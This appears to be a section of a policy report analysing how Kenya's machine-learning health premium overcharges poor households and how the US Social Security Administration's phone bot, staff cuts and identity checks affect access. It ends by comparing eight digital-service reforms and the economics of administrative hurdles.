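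A household can appeal its bill from a basic phone without internet access. According to K24 Digital's *How to appeal SHA contributions using your phone*, the member dials \*147#, enters a national ID number and chooses "Contributions Appeal". Accepted grounds include a wrong income category and a change in circumstances. But the regulations do not list the 43 variables or their weights, so a member cannot tell which answer raised the bill.

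### Why the model overcharges the poor

Two families can give identical answers and have very different incomes, perhaps because one has just lost a harvest. The model has to predict the same income for both. The best-fitting prediction is the average for families with those answers, which is too high for the poorer family and too low for the richer one. The model can therefore bill a family for more than it can pay even when it works as designed, whereas face matching fails by not recognising someone.

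The size of the error depends on R², the share of the variation in income that the answers explain. In a least-squares regression, the predictions vary less than the true incomes do, and their variance is R² times the variance of the true incomes. The prediction errors are also uncorrelated with the predictions. Together these two facts mean that, for each extra shilling a household really earns, its predicted income rises on average by only R² shillings:

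average prediction = mean income + R² × (actual income − mean income)

If mean income is KSh 20,000 a month and R² is 0.5, the model's predictions fall, on average, halfway between a household's actual income and that mean.

| Actual income | Average prediction | Correct charge | Average charge | Charge as share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 | 16,000 | 330 | 440 | 3.7% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 550 | 550 | 2.75% |
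| 60,000 | 40,000 | 1,650 | 1,100 | 1.8% |

A charge meant to take the same share from everyone takes twice as large a share from the poorer household as from the richer one. Because Kenya's model predicts logarithms, its predictions actually shrink toward the middle proportionally. If KSh 20,000 were the middle of the logarithmic scale, the model would predict about KSh 15,500 for the household earning KSh 12,000 and KSh 34,600 for the one earning KSh 60,000. The predictions would still be too high for the poorer household and too low for the richer one.

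More informative questions would raise R² and shrink the errors, but no list of household goods is likely to explain all the variation in income. The designers could also cut every prediction by a quarter, which would, on average, give the household earning 12,000 the right bill. But the household earning 60,000 would then pay only KSh 825, half of what it owes, and the scheme would lose about a quarter of its revenue from informal workers.

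The minimum payment limits some of the damage from overestimated incomes. Any household with a predicted income below about KSh 10,900 pays KSh 300, so an overestimate raises the payment only if it exceeds that level. But the minimum is itself hard on the very poor, since it takes 5% of an income of KSh 6,000.

### Rebuilding the model

In May 2026 the Guardian, the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and the European newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an audit of the system. Africa Uncensored had asked the Authority for the formula, variables and weights in August 2025 and got no reply. After Kenya's ombudsman intervened, the Authority named the survey and the variables that November but did not disclose the weights.

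The reporters obtained the survey and estimated the weights themselves. They split the households into urban and rural groups, fitted a regression to 80% of each group, and tested it on the other 20% by comparing predicted with recorded consumption. Lighthouse Reports gives an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones, so predictions for rural households are pulled more strongly towards the average.

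| Households in the survey | Result in the rebuilt model |
| --- | --- |
| The poorest | 80% overestimated, 16% about right |
| The wealthiest | More than 60% underestimated |
| Bottom 40% | 39% predicted to be above the bottom 40% |
| Bottom 25% | More than half predicted to be above the bottom 25% |

The last two rows show how often the model misplaces poor families but not how much it overcharges them, because they count a household placed just over the line the same as one placed far above it. These error rates are fairly normal for proxy means tests. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency in which such tests in four countries missed 44–71% of poor households.

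The model was more likely to misclassify poor households that had something usually associated with a higher income, such as electricity, a secondary education or a home in a richer county. The survey included an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a who sometimes skipped meals. They had a covered toilet and a radio, and he had done a year of vocational school. The model would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

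The replica may differ from the real model because the Authority could have cleaned the data differently or adjusted the predictions afterwards. The Authority has also said some of the questions the reporters highlighted were for future models and did not affect current premiums, according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026). If so, the deployed model uses fewer variables than the replica, and its R² is probably a little lower.

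Errors in real use could also be larger or smaller than in a test on survey data. Applicants have a reason to leave out a radio or a bicycle, because doing so would lower their bills. If the Authority has not adjusted the 2021 figures for inflation, its predictions will be low in today's shillings. But a family that has become poorer since 2021 may still have the house and the phone it bought when it had more money.

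These uncertainties affect the exact percentages much more than the main finding. Any regression with an R² near 0.5 will overestimate the poorest households on average unless someone corrects for it. The reporters' R² values are also close to those in a working paper on the same survey, co-written by at least one researcher who helped develop the official system. Academics at three universities reviewed the replica, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

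### What the designers knew

IDinsight, a consultancy the Authority hired to evaluate the model, told the government about the problem in its final report in late September 2024, days before the system went live. The reporters obtained a copy, in which IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and said the survey contained too many middle-income households, had very little data from the poorest areas, and was out of date after several economic shocks.

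No newer national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed corrections. One model would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and others would then place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would override some results, for example by moving any household whose head was retired or not working to the KSh 5,000–10,000 income band. IDinsight expected predictions for low-income households to improve by 7% but did not guarantee that the model as a whole would improve.

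When the reporters applied these changes to their replica, the share of households in the correct band fell from 54% to 47%, and more low-income households were overcharged. The changes might still have worked in practice, because the reporters tested them on the 2021 survey. IDinsight, which proposed the changes, considered that survey outdated and had collected new data of its own.

It is unclear whether the Authority adopted them. The Authority says it used input from outside experts, but the formula it disclosed in November 2025 was the simple regression.

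David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government had faced a choice between undercharging richer households and overcharging poorer ones, and chose to assess the richer ones correctly. He said a rich person who gets a low bill "will never own up", while a poor person who gets a high one can appeal. The Elephant, which published Africa Uncensored's story, also quotes an unnamed engineer who said officials asked whether the model could bring in more money.

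Khaoya's reasoning depends on poor people appealing and winning. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, appealed through the automated line. The Authority rejected her appeal without giving a reason. One case cannot show how often appeals fail, and the Authority gave no success rate in its published defence, though it promised simpler appeals and faster reviews.

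### The Authority's defence

The Authority argues that the old flat fee was worse, because someone earning KSh 10,000 a month paid 5% of their income while someone earning KSh 1 million paid KSh 1,700, or 0.17%. This criticism is fair, since even the overcharged household in the table above, which earns KSh 12,000 and pays KSh 440, would have paid KSh 500 under the old fund. But informal workers could decline to join that fund, and the new charge is compulsory.

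The Authority also says that the model favours the poor, because it assesses 92% of informal households at KSh 850 a month or less. Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, gives the breakdown:

| Monthly charge (KSh) | Share of informal households |
| --- | --- |
| 300–500 | 45% |
| 501–850 | 47% |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% |
| Above 3,500 | 0.4% |

According to these figures, about 55% of informal households now face a higher charge than the old KSh 500. The figures don't show whether the right households are in the low bands, because a model whose estimates are too close to the average would also produce many modest charges and very few large ones.

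The best argument for the machine-learning charge is that the alternatives also have serious faults. If the Authority asked people what they earned, many would understate it. Maritim et al. (2026) report that about 65% of the beneficiaries a ministry chose for a subsidy programme launched in 2014 came from the wealthiest groups. In a later programme, counties relied largely on health volunteers and village elders to identify the poor. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?* found that local politicians influenced the lists, and that only 48% of the 882,291 enrolled households had completed biometric registration.

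The audit did not compare the model with any of these methods, so it does not show whether the model is the least bad option. The government could avoid estimating incomes by paying for basic cover from general taxes. That would prevent exclusion errors, but it would cost more public money and subsidise people who could afford to pay.

### Registered but not paying

By August 2026, 32.2 million people had registered with the Authority but only about 5 million were paying, according to Kahenda, in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*. This does not mean that 27 million people were in arrears, because the first figure includes children and other dependants. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, gives a more detailed count for 31 March 2026:

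| Group | Millions |
| --- | --- |
| All registered people | 30.13 |
| Principal members | 16.81 |
| of whom informal | 12.6 |
| of whom formal | 4.2 |
| Active contributors | 4.78 |

About 28% of principal members were therefore contributing. If employers were paying for all 4.2 million formal members, only about 600,000 informal members, or 5%, were paying. The real number may be higher, since some formal members have presumably lost their jobs or have employers who are behind on payments, but most informal households clearly do not pay.

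The model's errors may be one reason few informal workers buy insurance, but there are several others. Few bought it before the reform either. The regulations require a year's payment at once, and Kenyans.co.ke's *Kenyans Frustrated as SHA Scraps Monthly Payments, Demands Full Year Upfront* describes a member who had been paying KSh 1,030 a month and then had to pay about KSh 12,000. The Authority offers an instalment plan, Lipa SHA Pole Pole ("pay SHA slowly"), but many people misunderstood it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenyans concerned over SHA premiums, confusion on dependents*. Some healthy people probably also wait until they are ill to pay.

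The premium can be unaffordable even when the model correctly classifies a household as poor. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi and has four children, badly broke her leg and needed an operation. The hospital told her to pay KSh 7,800, a year's premium at KSh 650 a month. Her friends raised less than half, and she went home and had the operation a week later. She has not been able to afford further payments or follow-up care.

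A charge of KSh 650 implies a predicted household income of about KSh 23,600 a month. If all four children live with her, that is roughly KSh 4,700 per person, well below the urban poverty line of KSh 7,193. She may have earned much less than the model predicted. But even if she had earned KSh 23,600, she would have owed the same amount, because the law charges households below the poverty line the full rate unless the government pays for them.

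Grace, a community health promoter in Nairobi, says most of the people she registers get the same KSh 650 charge. The Elephant estimates that this can take 10% or more of the income of someone below the poverty line, which is roughly right for a person living alone. For a family of four at the urban line, with an income of nearly KSh 29,000, the charge would be about 2.3%, slightly less than the official rate. So the model probably harms small households and families far below the line the most.

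The Authority could find out how much the model affects payment by surveying the true incomes of a random sample of members. If households whose incomes the model had overestimated paid less often than others with similar true incomes, the model's errors would be a likely cause of the missed payments.

On 18 November 2026 President William Ruto told parliament that 33.7 million people had registered, compared with about 8 million under the old fund in 2022. Africa Check found that official data put the old fund's membership at 15.5 million principal members and 14.5 million dependants in June 2022. The two schemes count people differently, but these figures do not support a fourfold increase.

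In July 2026 Ruto announced that he would drop a means test Kenya uses for university funding. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator, Boni Khalwale, asked him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and bring back the old fund. In late November the Authority was still using means testing to set premiums.

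## Fewer offices and an AI phone agent at US Social Security

The US Social Security Administration pays pensions, disability benefits and survivors' benefits to about 75 million people. It uses AI to answer the phone, whereas Kenya uses machine learning to set a charge. Since April 2025, people calling the agency's national number have reached a voice bot first. The agency has also reduced its staff by about a seventh, tried to restrict what people can do by phone without an online account, and set a target of halving office visits. It has limited access to human help, but callers can still ask for a person.

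### Proving identity by phone

In March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that people could no longer file claims or change their bank details by phone. Anyone who couldn't use an online account would have to prove their identity at an office. The agency first exempted claims for disability benefits, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, because staff have other chances to check identity while they decide those claims (Social Security Administration, *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements*, 2025). Then, in April, it said it would accept every type of claim by phone (Social Security Administration, 2025). Software would look for suspicious patterns, and only the callers it flagged would have to visit an office.

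The new check held phone claims for three days and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). Out of more than 110,000 claims, it found only two that were probably fraudulent. The check may have missed some fraud, but the agency dropped the three-day hold within weeks.

Changing bank details by phone remained difficult because callers needed a one-time code from their online account. The agency expected its new checks on these changes to affect about 5.8 million people and cost nearly $1.2 billion, mostly in staff time, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. A financial adviser in Houston described a client whose payments stopped after her bank changed its routing number and the agency flagged her account for fraud. The client borrowed money from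 her family and travelled 30 minutes to an office to fix the problem.

In July 2025 the agency filed a plan to require the same kind of code for four routine requests: checking a claim, changing an address, and getting a tax document or a benefit letter. It estimated in the filing that 3.4 million people would go to an office instead of using the code. Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025) reports that after AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, drew attention to the plan, the agency said the code was optional and always had been. CNN's *Social Security is making it harder for seniors to do routine tasks* found nothing in the filing to suggest that. The plan would have done the most harm to people without internet access, because they couldn't get the code from the website to make these requests by phone.

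### Fewer staff, and a target of fewer visits

The Social Security Administration had 56,645 permanent full-time staff in fiscal year 2024, which ended in September, and 48,430 in April 2026. The losses include more than 3,000 people who helped office visitors and callers to the national phone number, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*.

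More than 31 million people visited the agency's offices in fiscal 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices* (2025) reported that an internal plan set a limit of 15 million for the following year. A spokesperson said the agency was adapting to customers' "evolving service preferences". Michelle Spadafore, a legal-aid lawyer in New York, welcomed more online services but said some of her clients could not use them because of mental or technological barriers.

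The public did not change its habits nearly that fast. Offices served nearly 30 million visitors in fiscal 2026, about twice the target, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). *SSA's lead had set a goal of 200M online accounts this year* (Robles, 2026) reports that the agency had hoped for 200 million online accounts by the end of 2026 but had 105 million in September. Some visitors surely could have used the website but preferred not to, and others may have needed something it doesn't offer.

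Frank Bisignano, who runs the agency, told Congress in June 2025 that he was not "getting rid of field offices". A year later, Democratic senators demanded answers about closures (Wagner, 2026, *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano’s vow*).

Phone and website failures are harder to resolve for people who live far from an office. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* reports that Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to give the agency her new bank details. She couldn't reach a person at her local office or on the national line, and the callback she requested never came. The website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. Her payments had already stopped, and the nearest office she could use was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A US senator's office eventually solved the problem.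 The agency has since sent mobile teams to serve people in person in remote parts of the state, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026).

### What happens on a call

The bot asks, "How can I help you today?", and the caller answers in ordinary speech. It can respond to 74 common questions, according to the audit *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Callers can also use the automated service at any hour for simple requests, such as a benefit letter, a replacement Medicare card or the status of a claim.

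A caller who wants a person can say "agent" between 8 am and 7 pm on weekdays. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system says how long it will be and offers a callback. Callers who accept keep their place in the queue, but the system does not tell them when to expect the call. It tries to reach them three times. At the end of the day the agency cancels any callbacks it has not made, and those callers have to start again.

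Callers who reach a person may still not get help, because the agency now sends some calls for a local office to staff elsewhere. Michigan Public (2025) reports that these employees may be able to see what has gone wrong with a case but have no authority to fix it.

### What the waiting times leave out

The agency's main measure is the "average speed of answer", which fell to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026. The agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, so the figure is not, as most people would assume, the average wait to reach a person. The audit also reports the waits that this average leaves out.

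| Average wait, in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Callers who stayed on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Callers who took a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

In fiscal 2025, staff served 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and 23.8 million by callback. The published average wait was 15 minutes. If callbacks were counted as zero minutes, the people on hold waited about 53 minutes each. Callbacks took 109 minutes on average, so the average wait for everyone who spoke to a person was roughly 93 minutes, about six times the published figure. Waiting for a callback is much less tiring than staying on hold, but it is still a problem for someone whose payments have stopped or who can't answer the phone at work.

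The agency announced that the inspector general's audit had confirmed its figures, which was true in that the agency had calculated them correctly under its own definition. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Bisignano had lied about waits. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), he and the agency had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably, so it was fair to complain that their statements were misleading, whether or not he intended that. Still, all three waits in the table fell by more than 40% over the year.

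The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026. Staff may have answered almost every call immediately, or almost everyone facing a long wait may have accepted a callback and been recorded as waiting zero minutes. The agency could show which happened by publishing callback times next to the average.

The waiting times also exclude people who never got through. Of 93.5 million calls in fiscal 2025, about 25 million ended without service because the caller gave up, missed the callback, never received it, or found every line busy. The share of unserved calls has also fallen. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the Social Security Administration received 48.3 million calls and served 36 million of them, according to a table it produced, so about a quarter went unserved. In the same months two years earlier, on an older phone system,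 about half did.

These are counts of calls, and nobody knows how many people made them. Someone who gets through on her third attempt is counted as two failures and one success, while someone who gives up once and never calls again is counted as a single failure, even though she may have lost a benefit.

### Calls the bot "handled"

The agency says automation handled 40% of calls in fiscal 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many callers' problems the bot solved. The audit counts a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hung up before giving a response or completing a task. A caller who asks a question, gets an irrelevant answer and hangs up could count as served. Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that the bot sometimes treats a question as answered and ends the call.

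The agency asks callers whether it resolved their problem, and 87% of those who answered in fiscal 2025 said it had done so on the first contact. But it offers this survey only to people who have spoken to an employee. People who dealt only with the bot can leave feedback on the agency's website, but callers who can't use a website can't do that.

Early counts of automated calls were also too high. Until April 2025 the agency counted each response by the system, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location counted twice. The agency reported that automation served 24.7 million callers in the first seven months of fiscal 2025, or 3.5 million a month. After it corrected the method, the average fell to about 2 million a month in the last five months and has stayed close to that since. The audit's finding that the agency served 65% more callers in 2025 than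 in 2024 is therefore probably exaggerated.

### Did automation free staff for harder problems?

The agency argues that using a bot to answer simple questions lets staff "focus on more complex customer needs". This is reasonable in principle, because staff who do not have to read out an office's opening hours have more time to sort out missing payments, and callers who only want the opening hours do not have to queue.

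Some evidence suggests that more people now get through to staff. Between October 2025 and April 2026, employees on the national line served 40% more callers than in the same months two years earlier, while employees answering calls to local offices served 20% fewer. Together they served 34.7 million callers, up 12% from 31 million, even though the agency had far fewer staff.

How much of this was due to the bot is unclear. The agency also had a new phone platform that could hold more calls, and in July 2025 it began assigning about 1,000 office workers a day to the national line. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, three months after the bot was introduced, so the extra workers probably explain most of that drop. Those workers can't serve visitors on the days they answer phones. Managers told the auditors that they had seen no major problems in the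 offices, but the auditors did not verify this.

The agency's figures suggest the offices have coped. The average wait for visitors fell from 30 minutes to 21 between fiscal 2024 and the same months of fiscal 2026. But many more visitors now have appointments, and the time spent in the lobby does not include the weeks they may have waited for one.

People with complicated cases report less progress. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR, surveyed 187 lawyers and other advocates in May 2026. Nearly half said they could rarely or never solve a client's problem with one contact, and more than 70% said they typically needed at least three. An advocate in Oregon had a client who completed the final review of his claim in April and was told he needed no more documents. He had still received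 no money, and every call about it went to an office in another state that could only pass on a message.

These advocates chose to respond and mostly see cases that have already gone wrong, so their answers are consistent with 87% of surveyed callers being satisfied. But they cast doubt on the agency's argument, because complex cases are where the freed staff time should have helped. Without a similar survey from 2024, we can't tell whether these cases have become harder to resolve.

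### What happened when earlier offices closed

The agency's figures don't show how many people failed to claim a benefit because they couldn't get help. *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), by the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, comes much closer to measuring this by studying earlier office closures. Social Security offices help people apply for disability benefits, which involves long forms and a lot of medical evidence.

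Deshpande and Li used a difference-in-differences design to compare areas where an office had just closed with areas where one would close later. Places that lose an office may differ in many ways from places that keep one. Because both groups eventually lost an office, they should be more alike than areas chosen from the whole country, which makes the comparison more credible.

After an office closed, disability applications from the surrounding area fell by 10%, and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%. These declines persisted and were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings before they applied.

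The gap between the two percentages shows that the closures did more than deter people with weak claims. Suppose that 1,000 people in an area would normally apply and 500 would succeed, but after an office closes, 900 apply and 420 succeed. Applications fall by 100 and awards by 80. If the remaining applicants had the same chances as before, 80 of the 100 missing people would have qualified, compared with half of applicants in general. Some of the 80 lost awards may instead reflect people who applied without help, filled in the forms badly and were refused.

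Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey. An agency could therefore cause similar harm by cutting enough staff, even if it closed no offices. That has probably not happened on a large scale at Social Security, given the shorter waits in its lobbies. More people can also apply online now than when these offices closed, which should reduce the effect of losing an office. But people with little education or serious illness are among the least likely to manage a long online application alone.

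This research also suggests caution about the drop in disability claims awaiting a first decision, one of the agency's proudest results. The number fell from nearly 1.2 million to 911,000 between fiscal 2024 and 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Average processing time fell by 17%, which suggests that staff were working through claims faster, but a backlog also shrinks when fewer people apply. To rule that out, the agency would have to show that applications and awards have not fallen, particularly where offices have lost staff.

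### Speech, translation and help with forms

In theory, a good conversational system could reduce exclusion. People who struggle with reading or have no computer could explain their problem aloud, in their own language and at any hour. The system could take them through a form one question at a time and repeat anything as often as they needed.

Social Security's bot had trouble understanding questions. AARP made about 25 test calls in late 2025. On some, the bot could not answer simple questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, which has quite different rules. When a tester asked twice how to estimate a benefit, it recommended the website both times. When one of Dama's clients asked about a dispute over a disability overpayment, the bot talked about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships.

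Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested a similar bot under President Biden but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then its chief information officer, said her team had wanted to clean up the policy data first so the bot's answers would be accurate and consistent. Dama said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, and it may well have improved further in 2026. Twenty-five calls are too few to give a useful error rate, but they show that the early version could fail on questions many callers would ask.

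For each of the ways in which AI might help people who are usually excluded, the evidence is thinner still:

| Possible benefit | What callers and advocates report | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaking instead of reading or typing | Some callers don't know what to ask and get frustrated | Results for people with hearing, speech or cognitive difficulties |
| Service in other languages | Warren says interpreters are nearly impossible to get through the bot | Accuracy and completed requests by language |
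| Help with forms | The automated service takes requests for certain forms | Any test of whether it helps people complete them |

Warren made the same complaint about sign-language interpreters. She is a political opponent of the agency's leadership and gave no figures, but the agency has published nothing that refutes her. It told AARP it planned to "expand language support" in the coming year. Hearing difficulties matter especially because so many of the agency's callers are old. Indiana's call centres had already failed a deaf claimant whose relay service confused the staff, and a bot that requires a quick spoken reply might serve such callers no better.

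Dama's clients with mental illness or cognitive problems often need someone to help them work out what they are asking for. She thinks a chatbot can't do that. I think the best current models might be able to, since they hold much more flexible conversations than a system built around 74 set questions. But the performance of either this bot or a better model wouldn't show whether the other works.

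The Social Security Administration could test how its phone bot affects access to benefits by sending a random sample of callers straight to staff while the rest speak to the bot first. It could then use its own records to compare how many people in each group applied for a benefit, received one or had a payment restored over the next six months. This would count people who gave up, whom a survey of satisfied callers would miss. A bot that saves most callers ten minutes could still cause a few to lose their benefits, so the sample would have to include enough people with limited English, poor hearing or little experience of technology to produce separate results for them.

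The agency already reviews transcripts of the bot's calls to look for problems. Publishing the share of correct answers, by language and type of question, would be an easy first step.

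## Who was harmed and how quickly: the cases compared

The eight changes harmed people at very different speeds, depending mainly on how soon each person next had to use the new system. Times in the table run from the date each change took effect. "First measurement" is the first attempt to estimate how many people lost out or how much they lost, rather than a report of individual cases.

| Case | What became compulsory | What failed | Who lost most | First harm | First measurement | Correction | Evidence of harm |
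| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, banknotes | Paying without the two largest old notes | Supply of new notes | Cash businesses, probably day labourers | Days | About 1 year (rough), almost 3 (by district) | 83 days for withdrawal limits, 7 months for cash supply | Strong for districts, weak for individuals |
| India, ration shops | Fingerprint match | Link between ID and ration card | Households with no linked number | First monthly collection | About 1 year (survey), over 3 (trial) | 4 months for reconciliation; scanners stayed | Strong |
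| India, mothers' rations | Face match | Password or face match | Unknown; reports point to women with old photos or absent husbands | First monthly collection | None in 17 months | 7 months, partial | Weak |
| Sweden, cash | Digital payment of most bills | Access to an account or electronic ID | People without an account | Years | None | None for bills | Good on lost access, none on harm |
| Indiana, welfare | Remote applications and renewals | Document handling | Families on cash aid | First application or next renewal | Almost 16 years | Just over 2 years | Strong for food and cash aid |
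| Arkansas, Medicaid | Monthly online report | Awareness, internet access, state records | Eligible people whom state records missed | Third month | About 6 months | 10 months, by court order | Moderate |
| Kenya, health charge | Premium based on predicted income | Income prediction | Poor households with signs of higher income | First bill or hospital visit | Before launch (consultants), 19 months (outside audit) | None in 2 years | Good on overcharging, weak on lost care |
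| US Social Security | Voice bot first, online code for bank changes | Reaching someone who can fix a case | Probably people with complicated cases | First call | Under 1 year for waits, none for lost benefits | Weeks for phone claims | Weak |

### Why the harm came when it did

People buy food every few days, so a shortage of cash hurt them almost at once. Rations are collected monthly, so people with a missing Aadhaar link or a failed face match lost food at the first collection. In Indiana, new applicants had to use the automated system immediately, but most existing recipients could avoid it until their next renewal, up to a year later. Arkansas's rule delayed the harm by allowing two missed reports. A Kenyan family could leave a bill it couldn't afford unpaid until someone needed hospital care.

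Sweden's transition had no starting date. Each person lost the chance to pay bills over the counter when the last place within reach closed.

The interval between checks also affects how easily anyone notices the harm. Suppose 100,000 entitled people receive a benefit and a new check wrongly rejects 5% of those it tests. If everyone faces the check monthly, 5,000 people lose the benefit in the first month. If renewals are annual and spread evenly over the year, about 420 do.

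Those 420 are easy to miss among the people who leave for ordinary reasons. Wu and Meyer found that in Indiana, only 30% of people who joined TANF were still enrolled 12 months later, compared with 52% for SNAP and 76% for Medicaid. An official looking at the TANF caseload could not easily have distinguished a family that had lost aid over a missing fax from one whose income had risen.

Harm that starts quickly can end sooner. India's cash shortage eased within months, whereas a household with a missing Aadhaar link could lose its ration indefinitely.

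### Measurement usually came late

Some delay in measuring losses is unavoidable, but in several cases the government had changed course long before anyone produced a good estimate. Indiana cancelled IBM's contract more than 13 years before Wu and Meyer's study, and Jharkhand suspended reconciliation more than two years before the trial results appeared. India had lifted its withdrawal limits by the end of January 2017, but Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' district estimates of the banknote withdrawal's effects came out in September 2019. According to them, the early studies used descriptive statistics or simple national time series.

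Complaints, court rulings and obvious breakdowns therefore did more than research to bring about the corrections. Research came closest to being timely in Arkansas, where a survey was under way while the rule was still in force, but most of the 18,000 people had already lost their coverage by then.

On 8 August 2025, less than six weeks after face matching became compulsory for mothers' rations, India's government reported that 75.12% of eligible beneficiaries had completed enrolment, according to New Kerala's *75% of THR Beneficiaries Complete Face Recognition e-KYC Under Poshan 2.0*. But the government has still not published a count of women who went without food because the check failed.

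In Kenya, the main exception to late measurement, the government's own consultants tested the income model on survey data and reported its bias days before launch. Designers can test a predictive model before anyone receives a bill by running it on households whose consumption they already know. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, who investigated the system for Africa Uncensored, write that experts in Kenya and at international organisations also advised against using it. The government went ahead anyway, so early measurement was not enough to prevent the harm.

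In other cases, the warnings did not include numbers. Rizwan reports that unions representing Anganwadi workers predicted that face matching would fail for women whose faces had changed. Texas had already abandoned a system much like Indiana's.

### People without access, and people with a wrong record

Some people were harmed because they had no device, connection, bank account or digital skills. They include Swedes whom banks refuse as customers and the third of non-reporters in Arkansas who had no internet access. Others could complete every digital step but still lost money or food because the system had a wrong record, failed to match their face or overestimated their income.

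A Kenyan farmer may fill in the questionnaire correctly on a working phone and still be billed too much. Preeti, in Bihar, had an Aadhaar number but an outdated photo. Most of the cancelled ration cards in the Jharkhand sample belonged to genuine households.

Surveys of internet access and digital skills would miss these people, and giving them phones or training would not correct the error. Official statistics may even count them as successes, since an overcharged Kenyan who can't pay is still among the 32 million registered people.

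The Jharkhand trial gives the best evidence of how much the two problems matter, at least for fingerprint checks. Households with no linked number accounted for nearly all the extra exclusion, while areas with weak phone signals did no worse than others. Arkansas is harder to classify, because many people there had internet access but wrongly believed they didn't meet the requirement.

One person can also have both problems, as Renu did with her old photograph and absent phone. Front-line workers pay some of the costs. Rizwan interviewed Anna, a 59-year-old Anganwadi worker in Jharkhand who earns 10,500 rupees a month and spends nearly 1,000 of it taking women to an office 12 kilometres away, where the signal is strong enough for verification. The women may get their food, but a count of exclusions would not include what Anna spent.

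### Do hurdles screen out people who need help least?

Some economists would expect part of these losses to be useful. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that a government that can't observe need directly can use an "ordeal" to sort applicants. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of well-being to one applicant and 10 to another. A tedious procedure that lowers each applicant's well-being by 11 units will deter only the second.

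The first applicant still wastes 11 units, but in their theory she can end up better off, because with fewer impostors the government can afford to pay her more. In a worked example, they limit how much a low-wage worker may earn and still qualify. A high-wage worker then has less reason to cut his hours and pose as poor, so the government can raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575. The low-wage worker gains more from the larger payment than he loses from the limit. Jharkhand's government wanted savings instead, and its cardholders made more trips without getting larger rations.

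Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that such restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. A queue might meet that condition, since a well-paid person loses more by spending an afternoon in it. A confusing form might not, because Deshpande and Li show that the same model can produce the opposite result if the hurdle takes mental effort rather than time. Such a hurdle can be hardest for the people with the least ability to earn. Ordeals work by making people decide whether a benefit is worth the trouble, but a person whose worn fingerprints don't match can't pass a biometric check by trying harder.

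*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment in Indonesia that supports the screening argument. The researchers worked with the government to vary the enrolment method across 400 villages for a cash programme that paid families about $130 a year for up to six years. In some villages, officials listed possible beneficiaries, interviewed them at home and enrolled those who passed a test of household assets. In the others, people had to travel up to a few kilometres and wait in line to take the same test.

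Recipients in the application villages were poorer, consuming 21% less per person. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive the money, partly because the usual procedure missed so many of them. The researchers estimate that, on the same budget, requiring applications would reduce the depth of poverty by 29–41% more than automatic enrolment, even after counting the applicants' costs.

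The hurdle worked mainly because better-off people expected to fail the test and so didn't apply. The test was no more precise than Kenya's. Its questions explained about 52% of the variation in consumption, and even the poorest households rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing. Only about 60% of the very poor applied. When the researchers moved the application site further away, fewer people applied, but the applicants were no poorer on average.

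The US evidence points mostly the other way. When Social Security offices closed, disability awards fell even more than applications did, so the closures were not mainly deterring weak claims. Deshpande and Li put the social costs of 118 closures at 5.4 times their benefits, a net loss of $1.2 billion. The same calculation gives a net gain if only the most severely disabled people are assumed to deserve disability benefits.

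Hurdles at renewal are even harder to justify. Homonoff and Somerville found that people with later SNAP renewal interviews renewed less often. They point out that the date should make no difference if everyone who failed to renew were ineligible. Those who failed to renew because of a later date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the next year.

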